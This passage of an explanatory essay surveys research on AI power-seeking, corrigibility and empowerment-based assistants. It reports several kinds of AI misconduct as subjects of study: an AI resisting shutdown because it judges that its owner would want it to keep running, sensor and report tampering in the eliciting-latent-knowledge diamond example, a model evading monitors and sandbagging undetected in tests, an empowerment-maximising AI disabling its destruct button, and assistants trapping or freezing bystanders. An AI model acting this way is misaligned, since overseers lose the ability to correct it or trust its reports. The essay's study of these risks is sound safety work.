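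Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting options in this way. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, each devoted to something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going in. Either real agents would go in, which gives people an easy way to make them safe, or they would notice that all those states are much the same, in which case the number of options does little to predict what they will do.

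The same difficulty arises when the AI works for a person. A system that measured its user's power by counting options might trade their right to vote for a choice among ten thousand shades of paint. To avoid this, the system has to know which differences between outcomes matter to the user.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) compares positions by their *lotteries*, the sets of odds an agent in that position could give to the possible outcomes, rather than by counting. One position confers more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it than the alternative. If the position improves on the alternative in every direction, as one with more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. An AI could safely gather power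 of this kind for someone it knew nothing about.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, though. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents are likely to choose unless one knows something about their goals. With ten possible outcomes, his example works like this. An agent can veto one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. Or it can boost one outcome to a 25% chance, which leaves the others at about 8.3% each. The better choice depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes:

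| | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 91.7% |
| Agent likes one of the ten outcomes | 11.1% | 25% |

Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". A system working for a human therefore has to know roughly whether that person cares more about ruling out disasters or about achieving a rare outcome, but it doesn't need a description of their ideal world.

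Taylor's recipe could give the wrong answer here. A machine that wants the universe full of paperclips is very hard to satisfy, so it would choose the boost. If the humans competing with it mainly want to avoid catastrophe, an AI that copied the machine's choices would bring them the less useful kind of power.

The ranking problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-total control than about agents in a world like today's. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for such control, and seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life.

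An AI can be most confident of helping a user whose values and beliefs it doesn't know when it gives them control over everything, but it can't do that for everyone, which is a problem for the hopeful argument. Power in Tarsney's sense isn't always scarce. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power at least partly limits another's.

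### Having power and pursuing it

Something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of a billion dollars, which would help with many of his aims but would take more time to earn than it is worth to him. Bostrom's thesis conflates usefulness with being worth pursuing, because he infers that agents will probably pursue certain things from how useful those things would be to them.

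Gallow tests the inference with an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are random. In a one-off choice between any two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance or lead to more choices later. In many simple cases, the superintelligence also tends to keep its present desires. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources or staying alive. In one example, the superintelligence can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The bias towards later choices makes it more likely to play.

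Part of the disagreement with Turner is about what counts as an outcome. The agent in Turner's maze cares only about which states it visits, whereas Gallow's agent may also care how it reached them. If the same result reached by two routes counts as two outcomes, no position offers everything that another does, and Tarsney's simplest comparison never applies. People seem to care about some differences in route but not others. Most wouldn't mind which bank lent them the money for a house, but they would mind if their AI had stolen the money.

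Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that AI agents will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that neither Turner's theorems nor the usual informal arguments establish this. He would find more money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most shuffles of an agent's values would favour power, but this tells us little because training doesn't shuffle values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone with those two values swapped would prefer to rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person.

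These objections weaken Taylor's argument less than they weaken the fears it responds to. An AI built to gather power for a person does so because people designed it to, so Taylor doesn't need to show that an AI with random goals would seek power. The power only has to be useful to the person who receives it, and Gallow finds this plausible for at least some of the things on Bostrom's list. If Gallow and Thorstad are right, AIs with alien values may also compete less for power than Taylor feared, which would make it easier for humans to keep power.

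Human goals aren't random, so an AI that knows nothing else about its user can assume that they would rather be well than ill. Averaging over the goals people actually have should settle many comparisons that averaging over every conceivable goal leaves open.

The system will find it harder to guess what its user would give up for power. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and which would fail if it stopped to gather resources on the way. A user who asked for the milk might benefit from a larger bank balance and still not want to wait. Gallow also notes that choosing among more options takes longer, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment. So even when a system can safely assume that its user would like more money, it has to learn from that user how much time, risk and goodwill they would give up to get it.

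## Can people tell whether the power gathered for them is still theirs?

Suppose an AI system runs a shipping company for its owner. Every month it reports a higher value for the company, from $10 million at the start to $200 million after five years. By then the owner doesn't understand most of what the company does. She also doesn't know whether she could sell the ships, change the plans or replace the AI.

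The wealth could have stopped being hers without any change in the reports. The reports may be false, or they may be accurate but the AI has signed contracts that stop her from moving the money. Or she might be free to move it, but only because the AI has persuaded her to want what it was going to do anyway. She would learn little from a small test. If she orders a transfer of $1,000 and the money arrives, she learns that the AI allows small transfers, which an AI that meant to keep the rest would also do.

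Christiano's case for modest alignment assumed that an AI could learn a robust concept of "meaningful control", but he didn't define it. In this example, the concept would have to cover whether the accounts are true, whether the owner can act on them and whether her judgement is independent. The AI needs the concept so that it doesn't gather wealth she can't use. The owner needs some way to notice when she has lost control, because otherwise she can't correct an AI that has the concept wrong.

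### Letting people decide later

Christiano proposed that such an AI should keep humans safe, let them deliberate however they like, maximise their options in the meantime, and do what they want once they have worked out what that is. The shipping AI would protect its owner, build up wealth that she could put to many uses, and wait for her to decide what she wants.

This was roughly what he expected of a corrigible AI, but he thought the policy would be a more realistic aim if it followed from a reasonable utility function. In 2021 he tried to write one. The obvious candidate scores the AI by what people eventually conclude, but the AI could then score well by tampering with them. For example, it might persuade the owner that a rising balance was all she ever wanted.

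An earlier proposal of his had avoided this by defining human values as the outcome of an imaginary deliberation that the AI couldn't influence. He now wanted to use people's actual deliberation, an approach he expected to be safer and easier to build. But the AI has to protect and provide for those people while they deliberate, so nobody can isolate them from it.

His solution was to add a check on each short period, such as an hour. People have simple preferences about the next hour. They don't want to trip and break their necks, and if they ask for a hamburger, they want to get one. These preferences give some evidence about what is happening to a company's owner, but not about whether the company is earning money she can use in ten years' time. So for each period, she looks at the person she has become and says how much of her value was lost in the change, from 0% to 100%. Much later,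 when she has become wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, she gives a final score *F*, from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for one that people have used in the best possible way.

If *L*₁ is the loss in the first hour, *L*₂ the loss in the second, and so on for *n* hours, the AI's utility is

*U* = (1 − *L*₁) × (1 − *L*₂) × … × (1 − *L*ₙ) × *F*

The company's wealth matters only through *F*. The AI has a reason to gather resources the owner can really direct, because she can't use any others to bring about a future she would score highly.

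Christiano multiplied the scores because no number of good hours should make up for a disastrous one. Suppose the AI kills the owner and replaces her with a robot accomplice, which gives every later hour a high score. The hour of the killing, scored zero, would still reduce the AI's utility to zero, whereas it would lower an average over ten years, or 87,600 hours, by only about 0.001%.

Small losses also add up quickly:

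| Loss in each hour | Value left after one year | Value left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 0.001% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 92% |

A person can't tell by examining herself whether she has lost one part in ten thousand or one part in a million. This matters a great deal if some plans change her in ways she doesn't notice. If her errors are the same whatever the AI does, they shrink every plan's score by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. The formula also gives faster deliberation a higher score. At a loss of 0.01% an hour, deliberating for a week reduces the value by less than 2%, while deliberating for ten years removes almost all of it, so the AI has a reason to rush her unless she counts being rushed as a loss.

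Christiano thought the method of combining scores had many problems but that the general direction was promising. A reader asked whether an AI could make hidden changes that built up until the person judging it would approve of anything. Christiano hoped that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement would get an hourly score close to zero. That requires whoever gives the hourly scores to understand the situation as well as the AI does, which he considered the main part of the safety problem. His scheme lets people postpone deciding what they ultimately want, but they must be able to detect manipulation from the start.

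### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai's chess comparison was one reason to doubt that an AI can defer to people and still compete on their behalf. He gave another in the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay, arguing that humans make many mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, and that an AI that respects their short-term wishes will go along with those mistakes.

Suppose a small harbour will control an important trade route in 20 years. An AI's owner sees no value in the harbour, so her AI doesn't buy it, and a rival with alien values does. An AI that worked directly for her long-term interests would have bought it anyway. Wei Dai had the same worry about reputations and about technologies that take years to develop. Rivals could also look for an owner's errors and exploit them. He concluded there was a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-term success.

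Christiano answered that he meant broad preferences, like acquiring flexible influence. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower ones, and suspected that Christiano was using the narrow kind to argue that such an AI was safe and the broad kind to argue that it could compete.

Christiano replied that corrigibility was about users' short-term preferences-on-reflection rather than their current wishes. He argued that a wish to stay in control can only mean this, because users can't tell whether they are in control. If the shipping owner only wanted to believe that she was in control, a false report would satisfy her. On this reading, she wants the harbour if she would want it after understanding the trade route. He said the finished AI would learn from an even smarter system rather than be a narrow learner, and that system's valuations of resources would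 take account of everything an unaligned AI knows about them.

Having an AI follow the wishes its user would have after reflection deals with her mistakes. But Issa Rice, another participant in the discussion, observed that those wishes would differ from her current ones on many things, so an AI that follows them will often displease her.

Wei Dai then objected that this was no longer corrigibility in the original sense. MIRI had used the word for a system that cooperates with what its creators *regard* as a correction. The original motive, as he understood it, was to make sure that someone could always press the off switch. Suppose the owner tries to shut her AI down, and it concludes that on reflection she would want it to keep running. If it serves her reflective preferences, it will resist her. It may be right, but she can't tell it apart from an AI that has stolen her company.

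Christiano accepted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that wasn't corrigible, but suggested it might be wise to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard. He also argued that if corrigibility is easy to learn, an AI that resists correction is either doing something better by its user's own standards or making a predictable mistake, which a smart enough system should avoid. Wei Dai replied that the AI would also have to learn how its user would reflect, and could start from a wrong picture of the user's mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said this was where failure was most likely.

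The second part of Christiano's policy, keeping people's options open, is also hard for an AI that doesn't know what the options are for. Wei Dai compared the problem to a multiplication table. Someone who has memorised the table as separate facts can't extend it the way someone who understands multiplication can. Similarly, an AI that has learned only that the owner likes dollars won't know that she would stop wanting them if they no longer bought anything.

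Rohin Shah replied that the AI would learn some of people's final values, such as not wanting to die, and that keeping options open is a good way to help someone whose wishes are unclear. He described this as speculation. Tarsney's example of the veto and the boost suggests a middle position, in which the AI needs only a rough idea of those values.

### Making control the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI systems whose one overriding aim is to help a designated principal understand, guide, change and stop them, which would avoid the appeal to reflection. Such a system would preserve itself only to serve the principal, and would gather resources only as the principal directed. If the shipping owner told it to maximise profits, it would ask about the timescale, the methods it could use and whether to flag harm to others, and it would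 make sure she could halt the work at any time.

This goal is narrower than being helpful or good. In one example, the principal tells an AI to throw out all the food in the pantry, but it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. In another, the AI finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. This counts as a success because the principal can easily let the food get warm later if they meant to, but couldn't undo the damage if it got warm by mistake.

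The proposal's main attraction is that corrigibility might reinforce itself. A system whose goal is for its principal to be able to correct it has a reason to find and report its own flaws, including any that make it less corrigible. If this works, training only has to make the system close to corrigible, and the system will help fix the remaining flaws. Potham and Harms present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it on models of increasing size, but they report no experimental results.

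The reinforcement would work only if the system started with roughly the right idea of control. An AI that treated its owner as being in control whenever she approved its reports would get better at winning her approval. Harmful orders are another difficulty. Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the AI refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, but they also call for technical limits that would block some harmful actions no matter what the principal commands. Those limits would have to come from outside the AI's single goal.

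Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also wants a short list of values aimed at corrigibility. His reason is that alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even for rational agents with unlimited computing power and even if alignment only has to be approximate.

A more modest goal may be easier to achieve, but Wei Dai's objection about competition still applies. A system that stops for advice before every irreversible decision will be slower than one that doesn't. The owner also can't give good advice unless she knows what her AI knows about the company.

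### Facts that nobody can check

In 2020 Christiano gave a general account of why this is hard. He called information *accessible* if people can check it themselves, or if an AI system that has learned to answer questions they can check also gets it right. For example, a system that learns to predict what will happen tomorrow may also be good at predicting what will happen next month. Everything else is inaccessible. The owner can check what her bank statement says, but she may have no way to check how much money she really has, which depends on who controls the account and what would happen if she tried to spend the balance.

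Developers train AI systems by rewarding results they can measure, so training favours goals with measurable results. Suppose one plan would produce many paperclips, and another, equally effective, would leave humans in a good position to flourish. If people can measure only the paperclips, they can train an AI to find the first kind of plan but not the second. This could become dangerous even if nobody chooses paperclips as the goal, because a system that learns to collect reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to collecting it over the next 50 years, and gaining influence would help it do that.

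So humans can compete only if AI systems are able to use information about whether a plan really leaves people well placed. But an AI with alien values can compete by pursuing almost any measurable long-term goal that power helps to achieve.

Christiano expected humans to lose if they managed only by what they could measure. He imagined a company that makes every decision by comparing two options on some easily measured result. It would use up everything it didn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would get into trouble with regulators. A competitor could also offer it deals that looked profitable because the costs were hidden. The company would lose to an AI that could take the hidden facts into account.

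One reader suggested measuring a person's resources by how well she could do on average across many goals, much as Turner's theorems do. Christiano thought a way to find that average would be progress. But the reader acknowledged that the average isn't visible in any account, and the measure also leaves out whether someone is manipulating the person's deliberation.

Wei Dai then asked whether the user's preferences on reflection, which were supposed to correct the user's mistakes about resources, might be inaccessible too. Christiano said they might, because they depend on how good the user's situation really is. He also said that if unaligned systems recognise a valuable resource and aligned ones don't, researchers have failed to build competitive aligned AI.

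By the end of the exchange, Christiano had a coherent description of an aim for the AI that doesn't require it to repeat its user's errors. But he had no method for training an AI to pursue that aim, so Wei Dai was right that people shouldn't assume a deferential AI can keep up. His objection doesn't rule out such an AI, which might be possible if people could get a capable system to tell them honestly what it knows about their situation.

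### Getting a model to report what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem in a simple setting. An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans would stop a thief, but others would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

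A system that can predict the video from a camera it has tampered with must in some sense represent the tampering. The problem is to extract that information. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The shipping owner has the same problem, with her monthly report in place of the video.

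More cameras would help, but a clever enough AI might fool them all. It might also fool someone sent to look or, in the worst case, incapacitate them and write their report itself. Hiring an auditor may be no safer.

The obvious approach is to add a part to the model that answers questions, which Christiano and colleagues call a *reporter*. Developers would train it on simple cases in which people know whether the diamond is safe, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

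- The *direct translator* looks at what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters disagree only when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. If the people who label the training examples make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Preferring simpler reporters may not help either. When the model's picture of the world is much more detailed than a person's, translating it can be more complicated than imitating the person.

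Christiano and colleagues look for ways to detect a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, as opposed to a direct translator, which reports what the model predicts. Suppose the AI keeps accessing one part of a computer's memory. People think this is almost certainly harmless, but the model predicts a 49% chance that it will corrupt the camera. There is also a 1% chance that the AI really protects the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. When it does, people would consider tampering and real protection equally likely explanations. Across many runs, a human simulator would therefore report tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time, but almost never both together. A direct translator would report tampering 49% of the time and a safe diamond 1% of the time, and the two events would be unrelated.

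Developers could penalise reporters whose answers show the simulator's odd pattern. But a dishonest reporter could search for tests like this and adjust its answers to pass them, without revealing the information the model holds. The other fixes that Christiano and colleagues worked through in detail had similar counterexamples.

If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. They thought this could work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail in large models that had learned to plan for themselves. They expected studying a model's internal workings to have much the same problem. Researchers can read off whether the diamond is in the room if one component tracks it, but if the answer is spread across the model in a complicated way, they have to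 decide which of many interpretations is correct.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard, under which a method fails if they can describe one plausible model that defeats it. Their counterexamples don't show that these methods would fail on the models companies build. In 2021 they hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard.

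AI companies also have a more direct source of information, the *chain of thought*, which is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If the shipping AI wrote "the owner must not find out about this contract" in its reasoning, a second system could spot the sentence and alert her. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

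OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" across most output lengths.

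These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, the company says the trend shows the need for ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

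OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

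## What happened when AI was trained to increase human power?

If people can't trust an AI to report whether they are in control, researchers could try to measure people's control directly and train the AI to increase it. The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Experiments that use it come fairly close to Taylor's idea, because the assistant tries to expand what a person can do without finding out what they want.

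### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the standard formula:

Emp(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state the agent ends up in. *I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about *S*′. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

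In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A person who can reach five cells of a grid has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of empowerment. If an assistant opens a door and the person can then reach nine cells, their empowerment rises to about 3.2 bits.

Unreliable actions count for less. Someone with two buttons that always open different doors has one bit. If each button opens the wrong door 10% of the time, the person has about 0.53 bits. If a random door opens whichever button is pressed, the person has zero bits, even though both doors still open sometimes.

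The measure doesn't account for what is behind the doors, so it has the usual weakness of counting options that may not matter to anyone. It also doesn't always favour positions that are useful later. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows that in worlds made of separate states, like a grid, highly empowered agents are in central positions from which they can adapt to new tasks. This doesn't hold in general when states vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm.

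### Clearing the way to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks. An AI assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal the person is trying to reach. It simulates many possible futures, counts the different positions in which the person and the blocks end up, and favours moves that increase that number.

The alternative was *goal inference*, in which the assistant guesses the goal from the person's movements and helps them reach it. With the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side, 100 trials of each method gave these results:

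| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant didn't have to guess the goal, but it took almost twice as long as a goal-inference assistant that chose between two goals, one of which was correct.

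Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, with an AI copilot sharing the controls. Du and colleagues rewarded two copilots for landing at the site, which neither copilot could see, and also gave one a small bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so they used a rough substitute, the spread of the lander's final positions over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one given the bonus, which had learned to slow and steady the craft.

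A larger bonus made things worse. The copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, while a landed one has no options left. So the experiment worked only because the bonus was small and the copilot also had a reason to land.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) looked for a method that would work in more complicated settings. They used *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes rather than those they could take. The assistant learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. If that action makes what later happens four times as likely, raising its chance from 10% to 40%, the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 4, or two bits.

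Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, but it can miss power that people don't use. Someone who always goes through the same door has no effective empowerment, even if every other door is open.

The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored an average of 91 with the new assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the cook's aims, and 5 with one that used the method from *AvE*. The new assistant also did best in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. In one of them, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

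Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β*/*e*) × average reward

*β* measures how consistently the person chooses better actions, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward, but only over a long enough horizon and when the person's possible goals cover all states evenly. The guarantee is also an average over those goals, so it can fail for the goal the person actually has. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. A child would limit where they can go on holiday, so an assistant that only protected their options might hinder them.

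### Writing the predictable parts

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest computer code. These assistants often start well and then carry on past the point where the programmer had something else in mind. The new method, called Empower, teaches them where to stop:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
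2. Have a language model estimate how likely the text after the cut is, given the text before it.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−*η*), where *η* is a number the developers choose.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

With *η* = 0.32, the threshold is about 80%. If the next three words have probabilities of 98%, 95% and 90%, their combined probability is 84%, so the assistant learns to write them. If the fourth has a probability of 60%, the combined probability falls to 50%, and the assistant leaves that word to the programmer.

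The reasoning is that predictable typing carries little information about how the program will turn out, so programmers give up little control by letting the assistant do it. The assistant needs a good model of what people usually write, but it doesn't have to work out what the program is for. Its predictions might not match what an unusual programmer would write.

Google's Gemma 3 model played the programmer in simulated tests on 554 programming problems. With one of the assistants, Empower more than doubled the share of problems solved on the first attempt, compared with the best alternative. Gemma might have been unusually easy to predict because it had written the solutions in the training data, but Empower still performed best when a different model played the programmer.

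Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with an Empower assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Afterward, 78% said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

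For this study, Ellis and colleagues set *η* to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, because people in a pilot tended to prefer that value. So the researchers used the theory to explain why an assistant should stop, but relied on people's reactions to decide when. The results are good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weaker evidence that it made anyone more powerful, because preferences and accepted suggestions don't measure what a person can achieve.

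### No rival and little time

These experiments give some support to Taylor's second step, that someone gains power when an AI pursues convergent subgoals well on their behalf. The assistants helped people reach their goals without being told what those goals were, at least when the same obstacle blocked many goals.

These experiments don't test her third step, which is about competition. None of the AIs was gathering power for itself or for alien values, so nobody had to keep up with one that was. The same kind of mathematics could be used to build such an opponent. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains an agent to seek out positions where its own behaviour has the most influence on the future. A more direct test would put an agent like that in a world with limited resources, against an assistant that works for a human.

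Myers and colleagues point out that reversing a sign in their objective would train an "assistant" to reduce someone's empowerment, such as a political opponent's. The unaligned side could use the same methods to reduce human power and to build its own.

The tests were also too short to show whether people gradually hand over control. A programmer in a 15-minute trial has little time to stop checking the AI's work. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might correctly find that no single answer can do much harm, and still miss the influence the AI could have after a year of good advice.

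### Helping one person at another's expense

Suppose two neighbours share a corridor full of boxes, and an assistant works for one of them. The assistant moves a box from its user's path to the front of the other neighbour's door. The user can now reach nine cells instead of five, while the other neighbour can reach five instead of nine. The assistant's measure of success rises by 0.85 bits, since it doesn't include the other neighbour's equal loss. If moves like this keep raising that measure, training will teach the assistant to make them.

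Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this *bystander disempowerment*. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode and compare it with what the bystander would have had if the assistant had acted at random. Their theorem says that the bystander must lose overall if

*η* × *δ* > *ε*

In this formula, *η* is how many more harmful trade-offs the trained assistant makes than the random one, *δ* is the least the bystander loses from each extra trade-off, and *ε* is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. For example, if the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each of ten extra trade-offs and gains at most 1.5 bits from everything else, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

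They trained assistants in 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each set of abilities. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
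| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because its user never needed to go there. The assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander moved near the user.

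The two objectives led to very different results when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and stops them. The empowerment assistant already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it gains less from freezing them. If this is right, the empowerment assistant's better record is due more to how the researchers estimated empowerment than to any concern for the bystander.

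The percentages don't show how often this would happen in an office, because the grids are tiny and the researchers generated them so that boxes could trap someone. But both kinds of assistant worked in the same layouts, so the differences between them came from training and not just from a lack of space.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In a further experiment, the ordinary empowerment assistant harmed the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective improved the bystander's position in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached their own goals less often. A company selling personal assistants might not want to accept worse results for its users. The theory of helping several people is also at an early stage. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic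 Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves its main results for a single human, as a base case for groups whose members have different private goals.

### Adding up everyone's power

An AI that is supposed to protect humanity's power, and not just one user's, needs a way to combine many people's power into one measure. If it simply added everyone's power together, it could take away all of one person's power as long as someone else gained more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure designed to prevent this.

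They start with *V*, the probability that person *h* would reach goal *g* if they had that goal, given the limits of their knowledge and judgement and how the AI and other people behave. The person's power, in bits, is

*W*ₕ = log₂ Σ *V*(*h*, *g*)²

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. The AI then scores each moment by

*U* = −(Σ 2^(−*ξW*ₕ))^*η*

where the sum covers all people. The AI's objective is the expected total of *U* over time, with later moments discounted. Heitzig and Potham set *ξ* to 1 and, in their experiment, *η* to 1.1.

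Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2, or one bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses can reach four outcomes, each with a probability of only a half. The squares add up to 1, so that person has zero bits.

The second formula makes the AI give the most weight to people with little power. Suppose two people have one bit each. The sum inside the brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI leaves one person with no choices and raises the other to 20 bits, the sum rises to slightly more than 1, so the score gets worse even though their total power rises from 2 bits to 20. Because *η* is above 1, the AI also prefers steady power to a bad period followed by an equally good one.

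This protection weakens as more people could gain. With three people at one bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one person's last choice and giving the other two three bits each lowers the sum to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general rule that, for people who start with one bit each, no gain to *k* others can justify taking one person's last choice if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would therefore need a *ξ* of about 20. The 2026 version derives revised formulas from explicit principles and adds a setting for how strongly the AI should avoid uncertainty about people's long-term power.

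There is still little experimental evidence. In a 2025 experiment, a simulated robot was trained on a small grid where a locked door stood between a human and the human's goal. The robot wasn't told the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves them to a companion paper.

Heitzig and Potham base most of their predictions about such an AI on small mathematical models. They expect it to avoid offering so many options that people start choosing badly, and to ask for confirmation when people make mistakes. If someone gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delays do little harm, one request for confirmation raises their chance of getting what they want, after a small discount for delay, from 89% to 96%. A second request would lower it slightly.

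Other predictions are less reassuring. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It would usually let people pause it, but in most versions of the model it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. An AI could therefore resist its users while correctly following an objective based entirely on human power, because the formula can give less weight to people's ability to switch the AI off than to the help they get from it.

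The measure also leaves out the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand. People gain power from the findings they understand, so the score rises, but the AI may gain far more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are still becoming more powerful. It could be a serious problem for Taylor's argument, because humanity's share of power can shrink while the score rises. Humans would keep their share only if the AI kept using its extra power for them.

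## Do today's AI agents serve the people they act for?

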